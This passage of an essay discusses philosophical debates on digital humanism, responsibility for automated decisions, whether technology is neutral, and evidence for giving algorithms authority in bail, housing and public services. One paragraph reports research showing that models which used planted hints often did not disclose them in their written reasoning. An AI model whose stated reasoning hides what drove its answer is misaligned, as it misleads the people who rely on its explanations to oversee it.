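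The argument also fits some systems better than others. A housing score has an explicit quantity to maximise, and a car's collision software may have one too. Optimisation shapes a large language model during training, but the model answers a moral question without working out the value of each outcome. If someone describes the burning school to it, it will write ordinary prose about the pupils, the child and the teacher's two roles.

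### The Vienna Manifesto

In May 2019 a group of mostly computer scientists turned digital humanism into a list of political demands. More than 1,000 people have signed TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which covers privacy, monopolies and education as well as automated decisions. The signatories want humans to keep making, and be accountable for, any decision that could affect human rights, with automated systems only supporting them. They also declare that no technology is neutral, an idea some philosophers use to argue against the notion of a mere tool.

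The demand about decisions is sweeping if taken literally. It would seem to prohibit the Danish systems that settle most sickness-benefit cases without an official, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to security in sickness.

The demand also fits awkwardly with the philosophy. If software cannot decide anything, humans already make every decision, and the only question is when. Danish legislators and officials settled the rules for sickness benefit in advance, whereas a caseworker would settle each claim as it came in. Klaus Staudacher is a researcher at bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research of which Nida-Rümelin is a director. In *Digital humanism*, he writes that AI built on algorithms cannot decide anything, and also that it must never make ethically relevant decisions alone.

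The two claims are compatible if the second means that a person must look at the particular case before the result takes effect. Staudacher argues, among other things, that ethical situations are too complex and context-dependent for programmers to foresee everything that matters. That is a good reason to have an official examine a claim of exceptional hardship, but a weak one when the amount of a benefit follows from a salary and a date. A later plain-language version of the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, by the EU project EUDHIT, has the looser heading "Humans must stay in charge of decisions that affect rights", and a ministry can be in charge of a system without checking every case.

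### Bryson's servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar rule without a theory of freedom. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own but that are not themselves people. She defines a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action, so the term includes digital assistants.

Bryson argues that people design, make, own and operate robots, and that they determine a robot's goals, either directly or by choosing how it learns. When a tool causes damage, the fault ordinarily lies with the operator, who can sue the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She sees no reason to change this for tools with more sensors and more elaborate software.

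She worries about moral hazard, the temptation to be careless when someone or something else will take the blame. She compares blaming a robot to blaming only the privates for the abuse of detainees by American guards at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and sparing the chain of command that created the guards' working conditions. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. The ticket machine may offer more languages than a clerk in a small town could, but if the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise and order a taxi to the airport. Passengers who could once expect the help a reasonable person would give now get what the machine can do, which depends on how much the railway company chose to spend.

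In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson denies that anyone could discover whether AI deserves moral standing, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. They have to choose, and she concludes, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." This rule does not depend on her opinions about machine minds. She wrote in 2010 that machine minds were "not there yet", and in the 1990s she was astonished when well-educated colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that did not work.

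Bryson discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would rather mistakenly treat a machine as an agent than trivialise a being with a mind. She replies that this mistake also harms people. They may give a machine time and money that they would otherwise have given to other people, and the machine's owners may escape blame.

### Do machines act on reasons?

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's argument, unlike Bryson's, depends on the claim that software does not act on reasons. They reject "strong AI", by which they mean the thesis that human thought and computation do not differ in kind. They also reject "weak AI", the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking. Rejecting weak AI is bolder, since it implies that people can think in ways that no program will ever match.

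Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 to argue that human reason does not work like an algorithm. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and free of contradiction, some true statements about numbers have no proof in it. Most logicians who have examined the inference from this theorem to human reason reject it. A person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only by knowing that the system is free of contradiction, and nobody has shown that people can know this about a system as rich as their own reasoning. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves hold that any human belief could turn out to be false.

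In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin adds that even first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", does not allow algorithmic proof writing. This is true only in a limited sense. A program that works through every possible proof in order of length will find any proof that exists, but no program can recognise every case in which no proof exists. Results about arithmetic also don't readily support conclusions about a teacher in a burning school.

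Their other main argument is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a manual in their own language. Questions in Chinese come through a slot, and the manual tells the person which symbols to send back. The answers convince a Chinese speaker outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Better answers from newer machines cannot refute this argument, because it already assumes that the answers are convincing. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system and the whole system may understand. Philosophers still disagree about this.

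Progress in AI does count against some of the book's other evidence. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that image software fails at picking out a street sign, which any child can do, and that machine translation can never be perfect because the programs do not understand language. AI models in 2026 can recognise street signs, translate well enough for much professional work and write mathematical proofs that other software checks line by line. They also write long chains of reasoning in which they compare considerations and abandon approaches that fail. The claim that no software could simulate this kind of thinking looks much weaker than it did in 2018.

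Whether such a system acts on reasons depends on what acting on reasons requires, and one test is purely behavioural. In an example from the book, a father has promised to take one daughter to the cinema when he hears that the other has a high fever. If he asks a current chatbot for advice, it will probably tell him to take the sick child to the doctor. If he adds that the thermometer was broken and she is fine, the chatbot will change its advice, much as a sensible friend would. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would still call this simulation, because the chatbot has no feelings or intentions and neither girl matters to it. More impressive behaviour will not settle which test is right.

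The reasoning that models write out is also uncertain evidence. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and found that models which used a hint often did not mention it in their reasoning. A good argument on the screen may therefore not be what produced the answer. People also give sincere but false accounts of why they chose something, so this problem is not unique to machines.

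The claim that machines do not act on reasons also rests on a disputed theory of freedom. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that the dominant view among philosophers is compatibilism, which holds that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They reject it because they think a judgement fixed beforehand would not be the person's own. A compatibilist may agree that chatbots are not responsible for anything, but needs a better reason than the fact that chatbots run on algorithms.

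More recent statements about generative AI keep the denial but mostly limit it to present systems. In bidt's *Digital Humanism*, a 2023 interview, Nida-Rümelin called ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" that understands nothing. Staudacher warned in the same interview against crediting AI with abilities it does not have, "at least not today". In *What is digital humanism*, an article from about May 2024, Nida-Rümelin writes that people who treat ChatGPT as a knowledgeable and benevolent adviser are practising animism, the old habit of giving souls to lifeless things. He also sees a danger in the opposite mistake, arguing that people who come to think of themselves as digital machines will have no place left for personal responsibility.

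Staudacher, writing at about the same time, does not rule out AI with reason and freedom in the distant future, but he thinks ChatGPT can neither question the goals people give it nor set higher goals for itself. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld similarly concede in their book that they know of no argument in principle that only biological matter can have feelings or beliefs. The denial that AI has these capacities is therefore a claim about particular systems at a particular time, and it needs rechecking as the systems change. A chatbot in 2026 can object to an instruction and propose a different aim. Its developers trained it to do so, but parents and teachers also shape what people object to.

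The manifesto has aged better. In *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, a set of slides for a 2026 summer school, Prem finds the manifesto's diagnosis "still largely valid" and calls this surprising because it predates generative AI. It is less surprising given that the manifesto's demands concern rights and institutions and don't require a theory of the mind.

### If the premise falls

Even if some future system really does weigh reasons, people would still be responsible for how they used it, because a subordinate's ability to act on reasons has never freed superiors from responsibility. Ministers answer for officials who think for themselves, as officers do for soldiers. If the woman on the sofa loses the flat through an error, she needs someone who has to give her reasons and can correct the error. That person also needs to have something to lose, such as a job or an election, which a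 machine could lack even if it reasoned well.

The machine would be harder to describe as a mere tool. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves say that if software were conscious, people would have to grant it rights. Systems might respond to reasons without feeling anything, but if they had feelings, Bryson's machine servants would be slaves in the ordinary sense. She wants nobody to build such machines. That advice is useful only if builders can tell in advance which machines would have a moral claim on us, or if societies can choose whether machines have one, as she believes.

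The two approaches also give different grounds for refusing machines legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament discussed giving robots the status of "electronic person". Staudacher rejects the idea because AI lacks reason, freedom and autonomy. That is not enough to rule it out, because companies are legal persons and hardly anyone thinks a company has a mind apart from the people in it. Bryson's objection is stronger. She argues that owners who can shift blame onto a robot have less reason to take care.

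### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a difficulty for both approaches in a 2004 article on learning machines. He argued that it is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. The maker of a conventional machine usually meets that condition, and so does an operator who has read the manual. A learning system, however, changes its behaviour in response to data, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It therefore seems unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine instead seems pointless. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and he thought that societies would have to accept it or give up such machines.

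Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that with deep learning, even the programmer can no longer follow how a system arrived at its rules. But people still choose the system's goal and training data, decide how much testing is enough, put it to work in a housing office, and can withdraw it. Similarly, a dog's owner cannot predict every bite but can choose whether to take off the muzzle near a playground. If the people in charge knew that a system was unpredictable, they can be held responsible for using it where a mistake would do serious harm.

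Bryson's rule that the operator is liable first also helps when the developer, the supplier and the housing office blame one another. The applicant can hold the city responsible without finding out which of them made the mistake, and the city may then sue the supplier.

None of this covers a case in which everyone took proper care. Suppose the supplier tests its model thoroughly, the city runs it for a year alongside human caseworkers, and it then gives one applicant an absurdly low score for a reason nobody could have foreseen. The law could still make the city pay, as it makes manufacturers pay for some defective products without proof of fault. Having to pay would not mean that the city was to blame, and perhaps nobody was. The same can be true of a rare side effect of a well-tested drug, and people do not then blame the drug.

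Applicants to a public body, however, are owed an explanation as well as compensation. An official who has agreed in advance to answer for the system can apologise, reconsider the case and give reasons for the new decision. But if the model is a black box, even a conscientious official cannot tell an applicant why it gave her a particular score. The official can only explain why the city chose that kind of model, and the applicant may reasonably find that answer inadequate.

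## Why some philosophers deny that technology is a neutral tool

Digital humanists call software a tool, yet the Vienna Manifesto declares that no technology is neutral. These claims conflict only if a tool has to be neutral. The neutrality thesis holds that a technology favours no values or interests apart from how people use it, just as a kitchen knife favours neither the cook nor the murderer. Philosophers have attacked this thesis since the 1950s on very different grounds. Several conclude that technology should be under democratic control, but Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential, does not.

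### Heidegger and the wish for mastery

In his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger argues that a correct statement can identify something relevant about a thing and still miss its essence. He applies this to what he calls the instrumental definition of technology, which is that technology is a means to an end and something that human beings do. Most people would define it this way, and Heidegger grants that they are correct, but he thinks the definition doesn't show what technology essentially is.

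Heidegger argues that the essence of modern technology is the way it makes things appear to the people who live with it, as a stock of resources waiting for use. He calls this "enframing". In his example, a hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure, while an old wooden bridge leaves it a river. People become stock too, and he points to talk of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. In the housing office, the porter who looks after his father becomes a score of ten for local ties. On Heidegger's account, that change happens before any official uses the score, well or badly.

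Heidegger's essay is hard to use in politics. He observes that the wish to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control, and he asks what becomes of that wish if technology is more than a means. On his account, a council that audits its scoring system and orders improvements would still be treating the world as something to manage.

Heidegger recommends a "free relation" to technology. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) interprets this as a freedom people gain by learning to set technology aside at the right moments, such as by putting their phones away on a first date. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, focuses on what Heidegger calls "dwelling", a way of living in which people can encounter their own essence. Setting technology aside may be good advice for phone users, but it doesn't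 help a person whose city has given her a housing score, because she cannot opt out of it.

In *Democratic Rationalization*, a paper from the early 1990s, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg agrees with Heidegger that means are not truly neutral. But he objects that Heidegger argues so abstractly that he cannot distinguish electricity from atom bombs. Feenberg quotes a 1949 lecture in which Heidegger called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Reasoning this abstract cannot help a city decide which of two scoring systems to buy.

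In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, Iain Thomson replies that Feenberg exaggerates Heidegger's fatalism. Even if Thomson is right, Heidegger did not use his critique to argue for democracy. He told *Der Spiegel*, in an interview published after his death in 1976, that he did not know which political system suited the technological age and was not convinced it was democracy.

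### Habermas on experts and politicians

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) asked how experts and politicians should divide their work. His targets included the technocratic structures of universities and politics in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In a 1963 essay, he describes three models of this division.

In the decisionistic model, which he associates with the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. The choice of goals is ultimately an act of will, because no argument can show that one value outranks another. The council would vote to give waiting time 60% of the weight, and its analysts would build a score that applied that weight accurately. Voters could remove the councillors at the next election, but nobody would expect the councillors to have reached the 60% figure by reasoning. This model fits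 the neutrality thesis because politicians make all the value judgments.

In the technocratic model, experts report that the facts leave only one sensible option, and politicians approve it. The analysts might find that putting need first keeps the most people out of shelters for each pound the city spends. Anyone who concludes from this that the city should put need first has assumed that its goal should be to minimise shelter use per pound. The porter could accept every figure in the report and still ask why caring for his father counts for so little.

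Habermas prefers the pragmatistic model, which he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey and in which goals and means change each other and the public takes part. Suppose the analysts show that if waiting time is weighted at 60%, hardly anyone who suddenly loses their home will get a flat within two years. Councillors who wanted to reward patience did not intend this. At a public meeting, the couple with children complain that the score for need ignores the damp in their flat. The analysts change the definition of need, the ranking changes with it, and the council votes again.

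Such meetings are slow, and they favour residents who speak well and have a free evening. Habermas himself thought the conditions for this model were largely missing, because research took place inside bureaucracies and most citizens had withdrawn from politics.

Habermas is hard to class among the critics of neutrality. In a 1968 essay on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, he argued that technology belongs to a kind of purposeful action that all human beings share. The danger he saw is that technical standards will be used to decide questions that people should settle by talking to one another. So a follower of Habermas could regard machines as neutral and still distrust experts who present a choice of goals as a technical finding.

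### Winner's harvester and Moses's bridges

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines themselves could be political. In his 1980 article "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" he described two ways this happens. Sometimes the design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a community. In other cases, a technology requires, or at least strongly favours, a particular form of organisation. For example, Winner thought that any state with atom bombs has to keep them under a rigid chain of command, whatever its politics.

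Winner's example of the tomato harvester shows how a design can settle an issue without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California had worked on the machine since the late 1940s. By his figures, it saved growers five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, but it cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. About 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Plant breeders also developed tomatoes that were tough enough for the machine but less tasty.

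Researchers and large growers had worked together for years on the growers' problems, and Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against farm workers. A farmer with forty acres could not have used the tomato harvester to save his farm, however good his intentions. This weakens the reply that the machine was neutral because growers were free to use it as they liked.

Winner's article is better known for its story about Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1960s. According to Winner, Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses. This kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach, a park Moses had created.

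In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two conversations reported in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. An engineer who worked for Moses told Caro of an instruction to build the bridges low. A regional planner recalled measuring one with a yardstick and finding eleven feet of clearance at the kerb, when he had expected fourteen. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive and doubted that the bridges had the effect Winner claimed. American parks authorities banned buses and lorries from almost all parkways anyway, and other roads and a railway also served Long Island. Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little benefit.

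Joerges's case also has weaknesses. He acknowledges that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. In 2017 the urban historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances and found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on similar parkways of the period. Winner still repeats the story in a later preface to his book *The Whale and the Reactor*, reproduced online as *A Baleia e o Reator*. He adds that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for other political artefacts.

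Moses's motives matter much less for judging the neutrality thesis than for judging Moses himself. Joerges points out that Moses took care to fit each bridge to its landscape, and he may have thought low bridges looked better. Whatever his motive, an eleven-foot bridge will stop a twelve-foot bus until someone pays to rebuild the bridge, whereas a state can quickly repeal a ban on buses.

Software can work the same way. If a housing form rejects any application without a permanent address, it shuts out the woman on the sofa, even if the programmer copied the address field from a bank's form. A programmer could correct the field in minutes if the city has the right to change the software and somebody notices who is being excluded.

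### Feenberg's technical code

Feenberg argues that several designs usually work and that technical reasons alone do not determine which one prevails. Early cyclists, for example, could buy a fast machine with a high front wheel or a safer one with equal wheels. The safer bicycle won, and its makers benefited from all the later improvements. The high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early stage of the modern bicycle, but for years the two designs competed and served riders who wanted different things.

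Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for social choices that have become part of design standards. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, a commentary on his work, describes the code as established experts' view of which factors are relevant when they design a certain kind of thing.

His main example is the boiler on American steamboats, which often exploded. Philadelphia consulted experts about safer designs in 1816, and the Franklin Institute gave Congress a detailed report in 1837. Boat owners objected to the cost, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. About 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents in the meantime. The delay was largely political, since engineers had long recommended safer designs. The law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, and the accident rate then fell dramatically. Once the standard was in place, people no longer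 saw the valve as an optional expense and regarded a boiler without one as defective.

Feenberg concludes that Americans did not trade one good for another when they chose safer boilers. This goes too far, because somebody paid for the thicker walls, even if the money was well spent. But he is right that people stopped noticing the cost, and his observation also applies to scoring software. An auditor may check how accurately the city's score predicts homelessness and how much staff time it saves, but never question the definition of need, because by then the definition is part of what the score is.

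Feenberg calls his remedy "democratic rationalization". Weber had used "rationalisation" for the growth of calculation and control in social life, which he feared would lead to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg wants to keep the calculation but open technical design to people whose interests it has ignored. He notes that when the British Parliament debated child labour in 1844, factory owners claimed that their machines depended on small workers. Regulators limited child labour anyway, and industry adapted.

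The French Minitel is his model of how users can change a system. The telephone company wanted to bring France into the information age by giving subscribers access to databases. It feared that they would reject anything that looked like office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. That led some users to think they ought to be able to talk to one another. Soon many of them were using the Minitel mainly for something its engineers had not planned, anonymous chat in search of amusement, company or sex.

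It is doubtful that this was very democratic, since nobody voted, the company still ran the network, and each user acted for private reasons. The three households are in a weaker position than the Minitel's users were, because the housing office runs the scoring system and the households only receive the result.

Another of Feenberg's examples fits their position better. Rules meant to protect patients had kept most people with AIDS from trying experimental treatments. Patients used existing networks in the gay rights movement to campaign together until medical researchers opened up access. They too were subject to a system, and they changed its rules as well as their own behaviour.

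In *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement of his argument, Feenberg explains why organisations resist such changes. Managers have "operational autonomy", the freedom to run things without consulting the people affected, and they choose technology that preserves it. In schools, one of his examples, administrators once consulted teachers about educational goals, but test scores and rankings let administrators manage from above instead. If a housing department replaces its caseworkers' judgement with a score, its decisions may become more consistent, but its managers hear fewer objections from staff who know the applicants.

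Feenberg maintains that no technological imperative rules out a more democratic arrangement. The Soviet Union is an obvious difficulty for this view, because it abolished private ownership and still ran its factories from above. Feenberg answers that it had imported Western machines and management methods that already had this control built in. His answer is historically plausible, but it also turns the best counterexample into evidence for his theory. A stronger test would be a country that developed its own machines under democratic control, and he does not offer one.

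### How technologies shape their users

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies "mediate" between people and the world, meaning they help shape what their users perceive and choose.

His best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan shows the foetus as separate from the mother's body, so parents come to see it as an individual. Because doctors also look for signs of disease, parents see it as a possible patient too. They may learn that the child could have Down's syndrome and then have to decide about further tests and perhaps an abortion. The scanner doesn't determine what parents decide, but they have to make a choice because it is available. Even refusing the scan is a choice, one that their own grandparents never faced.

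A caseworker who sees a risk figure beside each applicant's name is in a similar position. In the experiment by Kube and colleagues, risk predictions swayed some of the participants who chose between homeless households, although the computer made no recommendations. This complicates the manifesto's demand that automated systems only support human decisions, because a system can influence a decision simply by informing the person who makes it.

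In the 1990s the philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed building moral aims into devices, such as turnstiles that stop people from travelling without a ticket. Critics feared this would lead to technocracy. Verbeek replies that devices influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so designers should try to foresee the influence and discuss it with the people concerned. Morozov's smart bus illustrates a risk of this programme, since a democratic majority could design a device that leaves a minority no room to refuse. Verbeek's examples also tend to concern one device and its users, so we learn less from them about who paid for the design and who has the power to stop it.

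### A papal encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV combines several of these ideas in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of May 2026. He borrows the term "technocratic paradigm" from his predecessor Francis to describe the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. Leo concludes that technology "is not simply a tool", because once people judge everything by its standard, it begins to determine what matters. A few pages later he describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance.

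The two descriptions are compatible. Leo writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence but do not understand what they produce and cannot bear responsibility. He also argues that every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises, so ethical scrutiny has to cover the design and the data as well as the use. If a system excludes people without any possibility of appeal, careful staff cannot make it acceptable.

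Leo gives a different reason elsewhere in the encyclical, writing that technology takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Someone who believes machines are neutral could accept this by reading it as a claim about people. The argument about what a system measures and ignores is harder to accept in that way, because the weights in a housing score keep favouring one household over another after the people who chose the weights have left.

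He worries that automated systems will make decisions about jobs, credit and public services without knowing compassion, mercy or forgiveness, a phrase he takes from Francis. Officials can be merciless too, so this argument supports human decision-makers only where the rules leave them room to be kind. He argues more convincingly that when an algorithm decides who is worthy and nobody answers for the judgement, the exclusion looks objective and is hard to challenge.

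Leo's remedies come close to democratic control. He wants it to be clear who must justify a decision and repair any harm. He also calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and sometimes slower adoption. He thinks giving AI good values is not enough if a few people choose those values. He wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections themselves, instead of only overseeing systems after others have set the standards.

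He also observes that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money, expertise and data. That would make it one of Winner's technologies that favour a particular form of organisation. It may not require that form, since people can run smaller models on their own computers.

Leo bases his position on a religious account of human dignity and leaves most of the institutional detail to others. Readers who do not share his faith can still accept his argument about design, because it depends only on what the systems measure and what they leave out.

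### Two meanings of "instrument"

People who call a computer system an instrument may mean that it is neutral, favouring nobody until someone uses it, or that it is subordinate, meaning that people set its purposes and can inspect, change or withdraw it. A system can have one property without the other. The housing score is not neutral, since it puts the couple ahead of the porter when waiting counts most, but it is subordinate if the council can revise the weights. An ordinary accounting program favours none of the households, but it is hardly subordinate if the supplier can change it at will and the city has no practical way to stop using it.

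The tool view needs only the second meaning, so the Vienna Manifesto can consistently deny neutrality and demand that humans stay in charge. But denying neutrality means that control over use is not enough. Because software is not neutral, the council cannot just buy any scoring system and tell its staff to apply it fairly. It also has to control the definition of need, the choice of data, the address field and what caseworkers see on their screens.

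If Verbeek is right, the people who supervise a system also see the world partly through it. After ten years of housing scores, councillors may come to think of applicants as totals and then judge the system by how well it produces totals. The council would still be formally in charge, but to judge the score it would need information from other sources, such as complaints, home visits and a sample of cases that caseworkers assess by hand.

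### Pitt's defence of neutrality

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended neutrality in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". He argues that artefacts neither have nor contain values, because values are what motivate people to act, and artefacts have no motives. He considers Moses's overpasses and asks where anyone could see a value in them. The plans show lines and measurements, and the structure consists of stone and other materials. If someone replies that the builders' values are in the bridge, Pitt asks whose, since engineers, politicians, suppliers and labourers all contributed and wanted different things.

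Pitt also thinks that talk of political machines distracts from the people who ought to answer for them. Bryson worries similarly about owners who blame their robots. The danger is real, since an official who says "the system is biased" may be avoiding the question of who bought it.

Pitt is right that a bridge has no desires, but critics of neutrality don't have to claim otherwise. They can say that a design favours someone if, over the range of uses it allows, it makes that person's aims easier to achieve than other people's. People can measure this, as they can the clearance of a bridge or the price of a harvester. It also doesn't matter that the builders wanted different things, since a bus too tall for the bridge will hit it anyway. Pitt could accept all these facts and insist that they are effects, not values. He would then have shown that objects contain no values, but not that they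 favour nobody.

His argument is more convincing for tools with many uses. The user decides almost entirely what to do with a knife or a blank spreadsheet, while a caseworker reading a housing score with fixed weights can decide very little. A chatbot is somewhere in between, because it can argue for any set of weights on request but relies on its training when nobody specifies one. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and officials can assess it for each system by asking how much the user can change.

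Even someone who accepts Pitt's position has reason to want control over design. If values belong only to people, then the people who defined need and chose the training data acted on their values. Some of them work at the software company, so a city that follows Pitt's advice to look for the people responsible will have to look there too.

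## The case for giving AI systems more authority

Officials make many public decisions without software, and advocates of giving AI systems more authority start with how well those officials perform. Some advocates want software to settle routine cases, while others want it to draft laws or cast citizens' votes.

### Inconsistent judges

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how American immigration judges decided asylum claims. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 5%. Judges there receive cases more or less at random, so differences between applicants cannot explain such a wide gap. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors call this scatter "noise", as distinct from bias, which pushes errors in one direction. A fixed formula avoids noise by giving the same file the same answer every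 time, although the language models that Pokharel and colleagues tested did not always do so. People are also slow, and American immigration courts had more than three million cases pending in 2025.

The most influential evidence comes from bail hearings in New York City, where a judge takes a few minutes to decide whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Under state law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 to train and test a model that predicted this risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

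Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although all of them see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 75. The researchers use the model to pick the riskiest ten of the lenient judge's 85 and count them as jailed, which leaves 75 people whose later behaviour is on record. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 75, the model chose better at the same release rate, and the researchers found that it did.

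In the study's broader simulation, using the model would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed dates. These gains did not require jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants. A second model, built to imitate the judges' usual choices, outperformed the judges themselves. That suggests judges often went wrong when they departed from their own habits, perhaps because of their mood or a striking detail in the courtroom.

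No court used the model to decide whom to release during the study. The broader simulation also assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, though a judge may have noticed something that the records omit. The researchers found that this assumption would have to be very wrong to erase the gains. They also checked whether the judges were pursuing other goals, such as preventing violent crime, but they could not check every possible goal. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the model's recommendations exactly.

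### What happened when judges got advice

Judges often ignore recommendations based on risk scores. Kentucky has required its judges to consult a risk score since 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests did not fall. Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

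Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. The scores changed individual sentences but produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young offenders. The algorithm rated them as high risk because young people reoffend more, but many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes. Judged by risk alone, this leniency was an error, but the judges may have been applying a different idea of a just sentence.

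Advocates of AI authority rely most on a 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of judges' bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. If that pattern is common, a court loses much of the algorithm's benefit by letting every judge override it. The court could instead let the algorithm decide and allow overrides only by judges with a record of improving on it.

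By contrast, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues found in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that showing a judge a risk score before bail decisions did not make those decisions more accurate. They also estimated that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, as would a language model. The Wisconsin score is a simple points system, much cruder than the New York model, and the trial involved very few judges. Still, a city cannot assume that its algorithm would outperform its judges just because another algorithm did so in a simulation.

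### The price of refusing a forecast

According to the argument from knowledge, if a system foresees the results of a decision better than even careful officials do, overruling it leaves someone worse off. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a government also fails in its duty to the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives.

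Flint, Michigan, is a clear example. After lead contaminated the city's drinking water in 2014, Flint had to replace thousands of pipes but had poor records of which homes had lead ones. Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and their colleagues built a model that estimated how likely each house was to have them. According to a 2019 article by Alexis Madrigal in *The Atlantic*, crews who used the model in 2017 found pipes to replace at about 70% of the homes where they dug. In 2018 a new contractor dug block by block instead of using the model. Its crews checked more than 10,000 homes and found lead pipes at 15% of them.

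Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the earlier crews had already dug at many of the likeliest houses. But the new crews also spent months uncovering harmless copper pipes while families elsewhere waited. The city worked this way because officials did not want to tell any resident that a computer had decided to skip their house. The advocates reply that the city was free to value reassurance, but should have said how many more months of lead exposure it would accept in return.

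Flint's model predicted what was already in the ground. Predicting the effects of a policy is harder, because it means predicting how people will behave under rules that don't yet exist. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested a small version of this by asking GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, most of which measured how a short text changed people's opinions. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, and it did just as well on studies that were unpublished when its training ended. People's opinions minutes after they read a text are far easier to predict than the effects of a tax reform, which people have years to adapt to.

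Someone who thinks only citizens should choose goals can still accept the argument from knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system called "futarchy", with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it, and the government would have to adopt those policies. If an AI system forecast better than the markets, it could replace them. The representatives would still choose the goals, provided they could put everything they cared about into the measure.

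### What current systems can do

Critics of AI in government have often pointed to its mistakes, but that argument has become weaker. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from real work products in 44 occupations, some of them in government. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. However, OpenAI designed the test and sells one of the products, and each task comes with clear instructions, which officials often lack.

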